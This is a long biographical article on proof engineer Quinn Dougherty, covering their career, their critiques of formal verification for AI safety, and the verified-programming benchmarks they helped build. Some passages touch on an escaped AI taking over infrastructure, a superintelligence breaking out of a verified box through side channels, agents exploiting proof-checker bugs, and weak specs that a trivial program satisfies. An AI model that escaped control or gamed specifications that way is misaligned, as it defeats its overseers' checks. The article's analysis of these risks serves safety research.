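# Quinn Dougherty: Career and Work in Formal Verification for AI Safety

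## Who is Quinn Dougherty, and how did they come to AI safety?

Quinn Dougherty is a proof engineer, someone who writes computer-checkable mathematical proofs about software. They work at Forall R&D, a small contractor, on the security of AI systems and the software around them, and they write the newsletter *AI Security via Formal Methods*. They post as Quinn on LessWrong, the forum where much of their public writing appears.

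### Specification, implementation, proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a program does what a written specification requires. Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. Its specification, or spec, is a precise statement in a formal logic of what the function must do. Here that comes to two clauses: the output is in ascending order, and it has the same elements as the input. In symbols, for every list $x$,

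$$\mathrm{Ordered}(\mathrm{sort}(x)) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{SameElements}(x,\ \mathrm{sort}(x)).$$

The implementation is the program itself, and many different programs, fast and slow, can meet this one spec. Even a spec this simple takes some care to write. It needs both clauses, because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first, since an empty list is in order, and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second. "Same elements" also has to count repeats, or a function that turns (2, 2, 1) into (1, 2) would pass.

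Testing tries the function on some lists, while a proof covers all of the infinitely many possible lists, typically by induction. An inductive proof shows that the function is right on the empty list, and that if it is right on lists of some length, it is also right on lists one element longer. For a program that sorts by inserting each new number into an already sorted list, the second step means showing that each insertion keeps the list in order and loses no numbers. A proof assistant is software that lets people or AI systems write such proofs and checks every step. Readers are likely to come across Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq, the name Dougherty uses in their early posts). According to AWS's *Isabelle/HOL*, Amazon's cloud business used that assistant to verify the Nitro Isolation Engine, a module that allocates computing resources to customers while keeping their data secure.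 Such work is slow, and the largest verified project Dougherty had heard of in 2021 was seL4, at 8,700 lines of C.

A proof shows only that a system's implementation matches its spec, the description of what the system does. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the AI company Anthropic and helps maintain the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that people care about what happens in the real world, beyond both the spec and the implementation. For example, a hospital could run a verified sorting function on the wrong column of its patient records.

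That problem gets much bigger when the program is an AI system and the property is "safe". The sorting spec mentions only the function's input and output. A safety spec has to mention effects on people, so somebody must first describe mathematically how the system's actions lead to those effects. This is the idea behind guaranteed safe AI (GSAI), the family of proposals that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named and defined. Their definition has three parts:

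- a **world model**, which sets out in mathematical terms what the system's actions do to its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states, also mathematically, which of those effects people are willing to accept;
- a **verifier**, which supplies an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

Under the definition, the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The world model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where possible. The guarantee must be quantitative, and it can be an absolute proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier uses more computation.

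Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also admit that the specification is hard to write. "Never take an action that may plausibly harm a human" needs formal definitions of harm and causation, for which they can point only to theoretical proposals. Dougherty, who is not one of the paper's seventeen authors, worked mostly on other things before starting a regular newsletter on the field in 2024.

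### From music to Coq

Dougherty came to computing from the arts. From 2013 to 2016 they worked in Philadelphia's music scene as a composer, theatre artist, improviser and organiser. Their personal site from about 2021 lists two later software projects. Dougherty started the codebase for the Social Media Analysis Toolkit and did much of the early work on it. The toolkit let researchers and activists search public social media data for signs of disinformation, radicalisation and election meddling. Dougherty was also a programmer and project manager on the COVID-19 Hospital Impact Model for Epidemics (CHIME), which used a standard epidemic model that moves a population step by step from susceptible to infected to recovered. The newest entry on the site was *Linear Algebra Done Right in Coq*.

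For most of 2020, Dougherty had what they described as a "python-ish/security job" at an employer they did not name. Their aim was earning to give, the effective altruist practice of taking paid work in order to donate from the salary. They had mostly taught themselves proof, first by studying two volumes of *Software Foundations*, a major textbook on programming language theory that readers work through in Coq, and then by writing small libraries of real analysis and linear algebra for their own use. Their formal credential was a nearly finished associate degree in mathematics.

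By spring 2021 Dougherty was living at CEEALAR, also known as the EA Hotel, a residence that supports people doing effective altruist projects. There they streamed their Coq work every Sunday, wrote some Ethereum code for a friend, and hosted the *Technical AI Safety Podcast*, on which computer scientists talked about their papers. In the second episode, the researcher Greg Anderson warned that verification creates confidence, which is misplaced if the specification leaves out some of the bad things that can happen. Dougherty quoted him that spring in an essay on whether people who enjoy proof assistants should take them up as a career in AI safety. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours had suggested the idea the year before, but Dougherty was mostly against it.

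Dougherty was still learning to do research. Their LessWrong posts from April to June 2021 include a call for people to join a forecasting and threat-modelling workshop, a request that readers write out their whole model of the alignment problem in fifteen minutes, and long notes on the handbook *The Craft of Research*.

### The apple game

Dougherty's first substantial research project was about cooperation between learning agents rather than proof. It took place at the fifth AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings together people who have not worked with each other before to try out a research question. That round ran online for four months with six teams, as the organisers recount in *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*. Dougherty worked with Ben Greenberg and Ariel Kwiatkowski on the tragedy of the commons, in which each party has reason to take what it can from a shared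 resource that nobody controls before the others do, and the resource runs out. The three asked whether a public reputation score would let self-interested agents trust one another enough to harvest sustainably, without resorting to violence.

Dougherty's team rebuilt a simulation that DeepMind researchers had introduced in 2017, in which agents move around a grid collecting apples. A picked apple is more likely to grow back if other apples remain nearby, so picking a patch bare ruins it. Each agent also has a "tagging beam" that removes a rival for 25 time steps. An episode ends after 1,000 steps or when the apples are gone. The DeepMind researchers had found that tagging raised rewards over time, because with fewer agents harvesting, the apples were depleted less. Dougherty's team found this alarming as a way to handle real scarcity. They also rejected an earlier paper's approach of building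 sustainability into each agent's goals, since real people competing for fish or water are unlikely to accept new goals.

So the team left the rewards alone and instead added a layer to each agent's view of the board, showing the reputations of the agents in front of it. Under fixed rules, an agent lost reputation for picking an apple and gained it for passing one by, in proportion to how much that apple mattered for regrowth. In another version of the score, tagging someone lowered an agent's reputation. The team hoped agents would learn to tag greedy agents and spare restrained ones. They trained groups of ten agents under three conditions: neither tagging nor reputation, tagging only, and both.

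With reputation scores, the agents tagged each other slightly less, but the effect on total reward, sustainability and equality was negligible, and much smaller than the effect of removing the beam. Dougherty and colleagues attributed part of this failure to their assumption that violence would go along with lower rewards. In their runs, allowing tagging raised total reward but reduced sustainability, so a score that marked down taggers could teach agents to cooperate with the wrong partners. It was also unclear whether the agents tagged greedy harvesters more often than careful ones.

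The negative result is weak because the team ran only one trial per condition and suspected that the ten agents behaved too similarly for reputation to be informative. A reader suggested learning the scoring rule, which the team had set by hand. In their September 2021 retrospective, they mostly regretted how they had used their time. They had spent months, most of the programme, writing their own version of the environment when they could have modified DeepMind's, so they ran the first reputation experiment too late to act on its results.

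### Squiggle and the "master plan"

In August 2022 Dougherty was a contractor at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that builds tools for forecasting and estimation. One of its main projects was Squiggle, a small programming language for writing uncertain estimates. In *What is estimational programming?* (2022) Dougherty tried to define the activity the language was for. Estimational programming is the practice of writing "belief specifications", which are written units of belief, such as a range for how much of a donation reaches its recipients. Dougherty wanted the uncertainty in these specifications to be explicit. They also wanted the specifications to be composable, so that one person's estimate could feed into another's and a reader could take the result apart to check it. As an example of what was missing, Dougherty cited the microCOVID calculator, which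 estimated the infection risk of an activity. Nobody could export that figure into a Guesstimate spreadsheet and weigh it against how much fun the activity would be.

One commenter objected to the post's comparison of one line of Squiggle with fifteen lines of Python. The commenter pointed out that the short form worked only for particular distributions and percentiles, and that a Python programmer would write the boilerplate once and reuse it. Dougherty conceded a transcription error in the example and agreed that Squiggle needed more options. Returning to the post more than a year later, they called the area "super underrated" but said they had done only a little of this work, on the side, for most of the past year.

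By November 2022 Dougherty was again planning to work on proof, now combined with the interest in cooperation from the camp. In *Master plan spec* (2022), a research agenda they shared for criticism, they expected transformative AI between 2035 and 2052. Just before then, they expected roughly 5 to 50 institutions to be competing and trading, with AI systems doing much of the negotiating. They argued that most alignment research dealt with one AI serving one person or group, which they considered a critical warm-up for the real problem of many AIs serving many. If two corporations let AI assistants negotiate a merger, both would want assurance about how the assistants will behave. Dougherty hoped to generate bargaining procedures with guarantees in the formal verification sense.

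They planned to start with a programming language for games, players and strategies. They would then build a proof assistant for game theorists on top of it, which could check, for instance, whether a pair of strategies forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The distant goal was programs that write cooperative players guaranteed to be correct.

Dougherty raised several objections to their own plan. They might be drawn to mathematics they found beautiful and inventing reasons for it afterwards, and they might never get anyone to deploy the result. They also worked in bursts, with three to five strong months for each month of burnout. One commenter expected institutional inertia and loopholes to defeat the plan, while another rated it highly but thought Dougherty's timeline for AI was too slow. Dougherty's later posts show no sign that the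 game-theory proof assistant was built.

### Paid proofs and failed attempts

On 13 January 2023 Dougherty posted on LessWrong about the Mid-Atlantic AI Alignment Alliance Unconference, a meeting where attendees set the programme. A month later they published *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof*, a short, scornful post against the method they had spent years learning. They introduced themselves there as "four years deep into proof assistants", which puts the start around 2019, and mentioned that a customer had once paid them a lot of money for formal verification. They didn't name the customer, who isn't identified in the public record. A footnote compares the developer communities of two cryptocurrencies, Ethereum and Cardano, based on an "anecdotal sense from my profession", which hints at blockchain work but doesn't establish it. In the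 comments they described themselves as a Coq developer and said they had spent about two hours in three years on the other main branches of formal verification.

In the same post, Dougherty mentions four or five failed attempts since 2021 to solve the alignment problem, each lasting at least a couple of months, but does not list them. It is therefore unclear whether the bargaining agenda was one of them.

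Dougherty's list of LessWrong posts has no entries between February 2023 and October 2024, and there is no public record of their employer in early 2024. A profile on the funding site Manifund describes their work as "off and on" AI alignment and projects for the public good in forecasting and reasoning.

In an undated remark in *Quinn's shortform*, Dougherty said they had taken a pay cut of about 50% to do nonprofit AI safety work.

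Dougherty later wrote that they had made the failed attempts "isolated and unfunded" and had burned out each time. They allowed that they could have been stronger, or could have worked from Berkeley instead of Philadelphia, but felt that funders had failed them and others like them. CEEALAR had supported them in 2021 and QURI had paid them in 2022, so the complaint seems to be about the work they did alone, on the hardest version of the problem. Dougherty gave few details. They were endorsing another writer's grim account of the field's incentives, and added that grifters could easily exploit naive fixes to the funding system. In a separate note, headed with an invitation to tell them they were wrong, Dougherty made a more pointed criticism, that funders seemed "particularly enchanted with evals", tests of what AI systems can do. They doubted that a good score showed much when it took elaborate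 prompts and supporting software to get it.

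## Why did a critic of formal proof take it up?

Dougherty doubted in 2021 that formal verification would make AI systems safe, mocked the idea in 2023, and still rejected most versions of it in late 2025. In the meantime, they took up the smaller job of proving that ordinary software meets its spec, so that a dangerous AI system has fewer ways to break it. They had allowed for that job from the start, so much of the apparent reversal is a change of goal. But they did change their mind about how useful a partial guarantee is and how much work proofs will take in the future.

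### The odds in 2021

Dougherty's argument in a 2021 essay on verification careers depended on whether anyone can write down precisely what a safe AI system would do. If safety is "formally specifiable", somebody eventually states it in mathematics and programmers find a way to build software that meets the statement. If it is "informally specifiable", somebody states it but proof tools can't use the statement. Dougherty admitted that this name was slightly inaccurate, since the only obstacle might be the effort required. But they thought needing ten times the engineering effort would effectively rule it out, so "intractably-formally specifiable" would be more accurate, if clumsier. If safety is "nonspecifiable", nobody ever writes it down.

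Dougherty leaned towards the nonspecifiable camp because they worried about the accumulated effects of many systems that each behave not quite as people intended. More precise implementations might not prevent that kind of disaster.

They also looked for work for a proof engineer in *Human Compatible*, the book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls for "provably beneficial" AI. Russell's machines would aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from human behaviour. Dougherty thought these principles might one day anchor a formal definition of "beneficial", but couldn't work out what Russell meant by "provable". The nearest thing in the book is a sketch of a theorem, that a machine built in a certain way will very probably behave almost as well as any machine could. Written out, it would look something like

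$$\Pr\big[\,V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{machine}} \le \delta\,\big] \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $V$ is value to humans and somebody has to choose how small $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ should be. Dougherty disliked having to choose. They cited an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which they took to imply that a design that needs such a threshold has already lost. They granted that this matters less for Russell's own fear, a gradual enfeeblement of humanity, than for threats where one slip kills everyone.

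Dougherty also raised the problem of adoption, which he illustrated with a story set in 2045. In the story, researchers publish a breakthrough training method in 2035, and companies soon build products on it. A complete formal specification arrives only in 2043, when careless versions already run much of the economy. The verification expert can publish a paper but can't make anyone use it. Dougherty quoted Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who had conceded in 1995 that the world didn't suffer much from the kind of problem his field set out to solve.

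They ended the essay by putting the probability that AI existential safety is not a path to impact for an expert in verification tools at between two thirds and three quarters. However, they had excluded information security careers from the essay, and wrote that verifying components of a system could be critically important even if nobody can verify the whole. Almost all of their later work has been in those two areas.

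### Four mistakes

By February 2023 Dougherty was harsher, calling formal verification for alignment "the trick that never works" and listing four mistakes that people make when they think otherwise. Dougherty wrote that the idea had once made them optimistic too. Only three months earlier, they had been planning bargaining procedures with formal guarantees.

Dougherty thought one mistake was to worry about what they call the spec-implementation gap, which a proof closes, when the world-spec gap, between the spec and what matters in the real world, does more harm. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dougherty had thanked for help with the 2021 essay, makes essentially the same criticism of formal verification. Dougherty's only real answer to him has been to agree and to choose problems where the world-spec gap is small.

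An engineer who worked on software for autonomous cars raised the best objection in the comments. The engineer agreed that nobody could prove a competitive neural network safe, but pointed out that the network sits inside thousands of ordinary functions. One can prove that a module doesn't leak memory, that it finishes in a predictable time, or that a fast version gives the same outputs as a slow reference version. Dougherty agreed at once and wanted to throw "the kitchen sink" at those components. Dougherty also described the learned parts of a system as an attack surface to shrink. These views make up most of the position Dougherty held two and a half years later, in 2025.

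Another mistake is to treat the proof as the product. Dougherty argued that a company that cares about proofs attracts people who care about proofs, while the dangerous AI will come from companies that make something people want. As an example, they compared the price of Ethereum, whose developers moved fast, with that of Cardano, whose developers used formal verification. This is weak evidence because Ethereum came first, as Dougherty concedes in a footnote. The stronger part of the argument is that proof engineers are slow, product teams resent waiting for them, and investors push to fire them. Even a regulator that forbade firing them would help only against some threats, because punishing a company afterwards is no use if everyone is dead.

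Specs also can't express what people care about, at least in any specification language with usable tools. Dougherty had spent almost a week trying to work out whether one could verify that a neural network had learned particular concepts, as a step towards verifying something like non-deception. They concluded that with great effort they might build a specification language that could keep up with the interpretability research of 2020, but not with later progress.

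One commenter suggested formalising the assumptions behind each alignment proposal and ranking the proposals by how well grounded their assumptions are. Dougherty had already replied that the hard part is finding the implicit assumptions, and that "formal methods do not second guess assumptions." When someone wanted language models to translate the English into formal statements, Dougherty answered that it would be hard to get any assurance that the two versions meant the same thing.

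### The alien's proof

The remaining mistake is to think that people must believe a proof. Dougherty asked readers to imagine that an alien sends a one-gigabyte Coq file, Riemann.v, that purports to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Running the file, they wrote, does not oblige anyone to believe the hypothesis. A proof that nobody understands is evidence like any other, and a gigabyte of text is too much to understand.

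A commenter asked what could go wrong, saying that a hardware fault was astronomically unlikely, though the file might contain a virus or prove a different statement. Dougherty thought a bug in Coq or a mistake in the formalisation was more likely than a hardware fault, but said their own point was about understanding. A friend of Dougherty's had proposed splitting a million lines into thousand-line pieces and sending them to a thousand experts. Dougherty guessed that this would give two or three times as much assurance as just trusting the computer.

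Something close to the alien's file arrived on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which at sixty characters a line is about a gigabyte. There was no readable paper. A written version had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics himself. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

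- The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent programs checked the export and accepted it.

So the commenter was right about whether to believe the result. The checks dealt with the failures the two had discussed, without anyone having to read 17 million lines. Dougherty was also right that believing a result isn't the same as understanding it. Torres (2026) writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks "do not explain the proof".

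The example is also easier for formal proof than a safety problem would be, because experts could agree on the statement beforehand. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years on formalisation, described harder cases in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Understanding the statement alone requires reading about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

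That reasoning works in mathematics because a wrong definition often makes a theorem false, and so unprovable. But software specs tend to go wrong by leaving something out, which makes them easier to meet, as when a sorting spec has only one of its two clauses. A successful proof then isn't evidence that the spec was right, and it doesn't narrow the world-spec gap.

### The turn of 2024

Dougherty explained their change of direction in July 2024, in the first issue of their newsletter. They said the earlier posts had mostly responded to the very strong claim that one can capture alignment in a spec and prove an AI system correct. The GSAI proposals attracted Dougherty because supporters treated safety as a matter of degree. Dougherty calls this the "swiss cheese" outlook. Security engineers call it defence in depth, which means using several imperfect layers of protection whose holes don't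 line up. Dougherty also admitted a bias toward plans that would use their experience with proof assistants, which had played a big part in their career.

The account fits the 2023 post well but the 2021 essay less well. In 2021 Dougherty criticized Russell's guarantee for coming in degrees, and in 2024 the same feature attracted them to GSAI. The career bias can't fully explain this change of mind, since Dougherty had the same skills when they wrote the earlier posts, but it may explain why they were willing to reconsider.

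Andrew Dickson published a long critique of formal verification for AI safety soon afterwards. He argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and gave NASA's Perseverance rover as an example. Its engineers used a verification tool to check that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. But Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson was responding to, among others, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. He argued that if such proofs were remotely practical, someone would already have produced some for their commercial value.

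In the comments he also criticized the idea of partial guarantees. He suspected that proving with even 50% confidence that a DNA machine will cause no harm would require nearly as detailed a model of the world as proving it with 100% confidence. If he is right, treating guarantees as a matter of degree helps very little with physical threats.

Omohundro wants to close the world-spec gap. He replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones for verification. He argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering already has formal models and design rules to build on. Another commenter objected that these models rest on experiment at every level, and that nobody given only quantum field theory could predict how water freezes. The gap is hard to close even between computers. A third commenter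 wrote that one can prove a program has no buffer overflows, but asked how one would specify that it never sets off an unknown bug in somebody else's database server.

Dougherty agreed with Dickson on most of the substance but with Omohundro on what to do next. They thought that Tegmark and Omohundro's paper had sounded too much like the strong claim Dougherty had mocked in 2023, and that Dickson should be satisfied if GSAI was one layer among several. Dougherty didn't drop the agenda, because Omohundro had remarked in the same thread that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. From this remark Dougherty drew a version they "almost" endorsed, in which GSAI is about software whose extremely powerful developers happen to be AIs, and not about AI at all. This version doesn't answer Dickson's point about partial guarantees for physical systems, though that point matters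 less to Dougherty, who has given up on proving things about DNA machines.

### What Dougherty rejected and supported in late 2025

In a late 2025 statement of their views, Dougherty again rejected specs for human values. They expected a powerful optimiser to exploit whatever such a spec left out, and thought the same was true even for mechanical engineering, "unless you're Steve". Steve Omohundro had told them by email that he would rather try to close the world-spec gap than fully embrace defence in depth. Dougherty answered that their own programme doesn't depend on whether he succeeds.

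They also gave up on proving things about neural networks themselves, and their view of one paper on the subject had changed. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The obvious proof runs the network on every possible input. Gross and colleagues wrote shorter proofs by working out how the network reaches its answers and ignoring the parts that hardly matter. Researchers often test whether a part matters by replacing it with its average value, but a proof has to assume the worst value the part could take. Dougherty called the work "a big leap forward" in July 2024.

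By late 2025 Dougherty considered it approximately a negative result because of how the required computation grows. For a toy problem, the proofs took only slightly less computation than the cube of the network's width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each word or symbol. At the full cube, doubling the width multiplies the computation by eight. Dougherty saw no hope of doing that much computation for a real language model and called the whole approach a nonstarter.

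Dougherty supported hardening infrastructure. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI had told them that their survival plan relied heavily on SSH, the standard way to log in to remote computers, and asked whether Dougherty could make sure it wasn't broken. Project Everest had spent years on verified software for secure web connections, and Dougherty hoped that AI provers would make such work much faster, which is their answer to the old complaint that proof teams are slow and expensive. They also argued that securing the power grid beyond what ordinary threats would justify might make it harder for a model that had escaped its developers to take over. Finally, they wanted AI systems to affect the world only through code that comes with a proof that it meets a spec written by human overseers.

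Dougherty acknowledged that a proof doesn't close the world-spec gap or rule out side channels, which are routes of attack that the spec doesn't model, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws. They expected that a sufficiently superintelligent AI could still get out of a verified box. According to a footnote, the methods work for pure functions, which turn an input into an output and affect nothing else, but verifying anything that affects its surroundings is technology for the far future. That claim is in tension with the plan, since SSH does little except send, receive and run things. It also seems too pessimistic, given that seL4, the verified system Dougherty cited in 2021, is the core of an operating system.

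The programs that check proofs can have bugs too. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them, and there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean and its rivals (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had seen no AI agent exploit such a bug unless somebody asked it to. But he and others wanted more protection, so they encouraged people to write independent checkers, of which there are now 36. He also wrote one that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Even to certify a pure theorem, the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on several imperfect layers of protection, as in the swiss cheese model. They used Breitner's checker on Alpöge's file, and ran the checks on an inert export that any malicious code in the original could not reach.

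### The bet on provers

Dougherty's plan rests on what they call "a specific bet" that, on the way to superintelligence, AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes catastrophic. When they started the newsletter in July 2024, a DeepMind system had just reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

The first half of the bet now looks very good. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes completed a twenty-year-old list of 100 challenge theorems. The proof ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. Axiom's classification followed in October. Both translated mathematics people had already worked out, but the Riemann proof in November was new. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*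 (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns about formalising in haste but still calls AI remarkably good at proving theorems. No human team has produced machine-checked proofs on anything like this scale.

It is less clear how far this carries over to software, and in 2024 Dougherty warned against assuming that it would. Proofs and programs are closely related in theory, but Mathlib favours classical mathematics, in which one can prove that something exists without giving a way to compute it. Dougherty's benchmark FVAPPS tests verified programming directly. Specs are another problem, because nobody has a statement of what SSH must do that is as well vetted as Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Even in mathematics, a formal statement can fail to match the claim it is meant to express. According to Xena, of about 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October,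 some 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

The other half of the bet is that superhuman provers will come first, and so far that order has held. Yudkowsky draws a darker conclusion from the same events. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment in which he argues that methods capable of proving the hypothesis should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including building better AI. He adds that a week earlier forecasters had expected the proof in 2035. If he is right, superhuman provers will come first, but only by a little, and Dougherty needs time in between for people to write specs, generate the proofs and install the verified software. Dougherty warned in 2021 that programmers' tools and habits change too slowly to help if AI advances very fast, unless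 somebody starts well in advance.

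## What do Dougherty's benchmarks measure, and what did they find?

In 2025 Dougherty helped build two benchmarks that test whether AI models can write programs and prove them correct. At the time, models could usually write the program but not the proof. By 2026 AI agents could prove most small functions correct, and the weak point of such benchmarks was their specs, which often accepted incorrect programs or rejected correct ones.

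The papers on both benchmarks, from February and September 2025, list Dougherty at the Beneficial AI Foundation. Neither paper gives the dates of Dougherty's job there, but work on the first benchmark had begun by October 2024.

### How FVAPPS works

Dougherty and Mehta (2025), in *Proving the Coding Interview*, introduced FVAPPS, which stands for Formally Verified Automated Programming Progress Standards. Ronak Mehta was an independent researcher. The two started from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming puzzles of the kind that companies set in job interviews. Each puzzle comes with an English description, correct solutions in Python and a few test cases. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to turn these puzzles into Lean problems in five stages:

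1. Sonnet puts a puzzle's test cases and one of its solutions into a single Python file with a standard layout.
2. Sonnet writes property tests in Python. Each one states something that should hold for every input, and a testing tool tries it on many generated inputs.
3. Sonnet restates the properties as Lean theorems. It leaves the program and the proofs blank, and Lean checks only that the statements are well formed.
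4. A script converts the test cases to Lean, and Sonnet translates the Python solution. The solution has to pass the tests.
5. A Lean library called Plausible searches for inputs on which that solution violates a theorem. The pipeline throws out any theorem that fails.

When Sonnet makes a mistake, the pipeline sends it the error message and lets it try again, up to five times in the early stages and ten in the fourth. 4,715 problems got through the first three stages, 2,089 also got through the fourth, and 1,083 got through all five. Dougherty and Mehta released all 4,715, each tagged by how far it got. Whoever takes the test has to write the missing program and then prove the theorems about it, usually four.

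### The first scores

In November 2024 Dougherty and Mehta tested two models on 101 problems chosen randomly from the benchmark. The problems contained 406 theorems, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 121 (30%) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 74 (18%). Both models saw the English description and Lean's error messages, and had up to 50 tries at each theorem. They did much better at writing the programs. Sonnet wrote all but seven of them, and Gemini wrote 71.

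It is unclear how many problems these proofs came from, because the paper's text gives 43 problems with at least one proved theorem for Sonnet and 23 for Gemini, while its results table gives 60 and 43. The theorem counts are more reliable, but they overstate what the models achieved. Dougherty and Mehta sorted the proofs of the first two theorems in each problem by hand, and listed only nine of Sonnet's and five of Gemini's as "actually nontrivial". Many of the rest proved that a natural number isn't negative, or only checked a single case. The comparison also favours Sonnet, because Sonnet wrote the theorems and a problem could reach the two higher tiers only if Sonnet had already programmed a solution.

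Sonnet often made the proofs harder by writing loops that update variables. A recursive program, which handles a list one element at a time, is much better suited to proof by induction.

One human also spent ten hours on one problem. They finished the function, which required proving that two recursive parts of it always stop, but didn't prove any of the theorems. Dougherty and Mehta concluded that a full human baseline wasn't feasible.

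### The election puzzle

The problem the human tried, sample 23, also shows what is wrong with some of the specs. A candidate wants everyone's vote as cheaply as possible. Each voter has a price, and also a threshold: once that many other people support the candidate, the voter joins for free. The program has to calculate the least the candidate can spend. FVAPPS asks for proofs of four theorems about it:

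- The answer is at least zero.
- The answer is at most the sum of all the voters' prices.
- If every voter has a threshold of zero, the answer is zero.
- If there is one voter, with a threshold of zero and a price of five, the answer is zero.

All four theorems are true of a correct program, but also of one that ignores its input and always returns zero. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes that program and short proofs of the theorems.

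The zero program gets the puzzle's example wrong. That example has five voters, with thresholds of 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The fifth voter can never join for free, because there are only four others, so the candidate has to pay that voter. The first voter then joins, followed by the second and third, and then the fourth. The right answer is therefore the fifth voter's price, and the zero program would fail a unit test based on this example.

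The theorems fail to do so because they only limit how high the answer can be. A full spec must also stop it from being too low. Call a set of voters $S$ "winning" if paying them is enough to bring in everybody else. Then the answer $r$ should satisfy

$$\big(\text{for every winning } S,\ r \le \mathrm{cost}(S)\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\text{for some winning } S,\ r = \mathrm{cost}(S)\big).$$

The left half means that the candidate can't win for less than $r$, and the right half means that the candidate can win for exactly $r$. Because $r$ is a natural number, all four FVAPPS theorems follow from the left half, which zero always satisfies.

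The puzzle is a small example of the world-spec gap. The plausibility check can't catch this kind of mistake because it tests for theorems that are false of a correct program, and these theorems are true but too weak. Only the unit tests are left to catch it, and more than half of the 4,715 problems never got through that stage.

It also makes low scores hard to interpret. Sonnet wrote a real solution to the election puzzle but failed to prove the second theorem about it in 100 rounds, although that proof takes one line for the zero program.

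### Writing specs by hand

Dougherty and Mehta had warned that their theorems might not cover every property one would want. Within months, two other groups published Lean benchmarks meant to do better. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticised FVAPPS for lacking human validation and quality control. That is a little harsh, given the last two stages of the pipeline, but Dougherty and Mehta had only spot-checked the results by hand. At least two authors reviewed each of VERINA's 189 problems. Thakur and colleagues called the FVAPPS specs "easily hackable" and wrote their own for the 161 problems in CLEVER. Dougherty told newsletter readers that both benchmarks were intended to fix some of the issues with FVAPPS, especially incomplete specs.

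Writing specs by hand is slow. Each spec in CLEVER took an average of 25 minutes to write and 15 to review. At that rate, specs for the 4,715 FVAPPS problems would have taken over 3,000 hours.

CLEVER also requires more of a model. The model has to write its own spec from the English description and prove it equivalent to a hidden one, then write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden spec. In the original tests, no model completed all of these steps for more than one problem, which was to add two integers. On VERINA, OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model that Ye and colleagues tried, produced a successful proof for 4.9% of problems with one attempt at each.

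But people make mistakes in specs too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER and found arguably wrong specs in 80 of the 161 problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. In 15 problems, the spec had "and" where it needed "if ... then". Such a spec requires the input to be valid, which no program can guarantee, when it should only require the right output for valid inputs.

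The audit also found that a proof can often succeed even when the spec is wrong. In 81 problems, the spec or a definition it used was flawed, and Claude Opus 4.6 still wrote programs and proved that they met the spec for 34 of them. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems where the mistake made the spec weaker, but on only 21 of the other 64.

### The vericoding benchmark

The Foundation's second benchmark, *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), was a bigger project. Dougherty was tenth of its thirteen authors, eight of whom were at the Foundation and five at MIT. The MIT group included Max Tegmark, and Dougherty had criticised an earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. The 2025 paper defines "vericoding" as having a language model write verified code from a formal spec, in contrast to "vibe coding", in which the model works from an English description and the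 code isn't proved correct.

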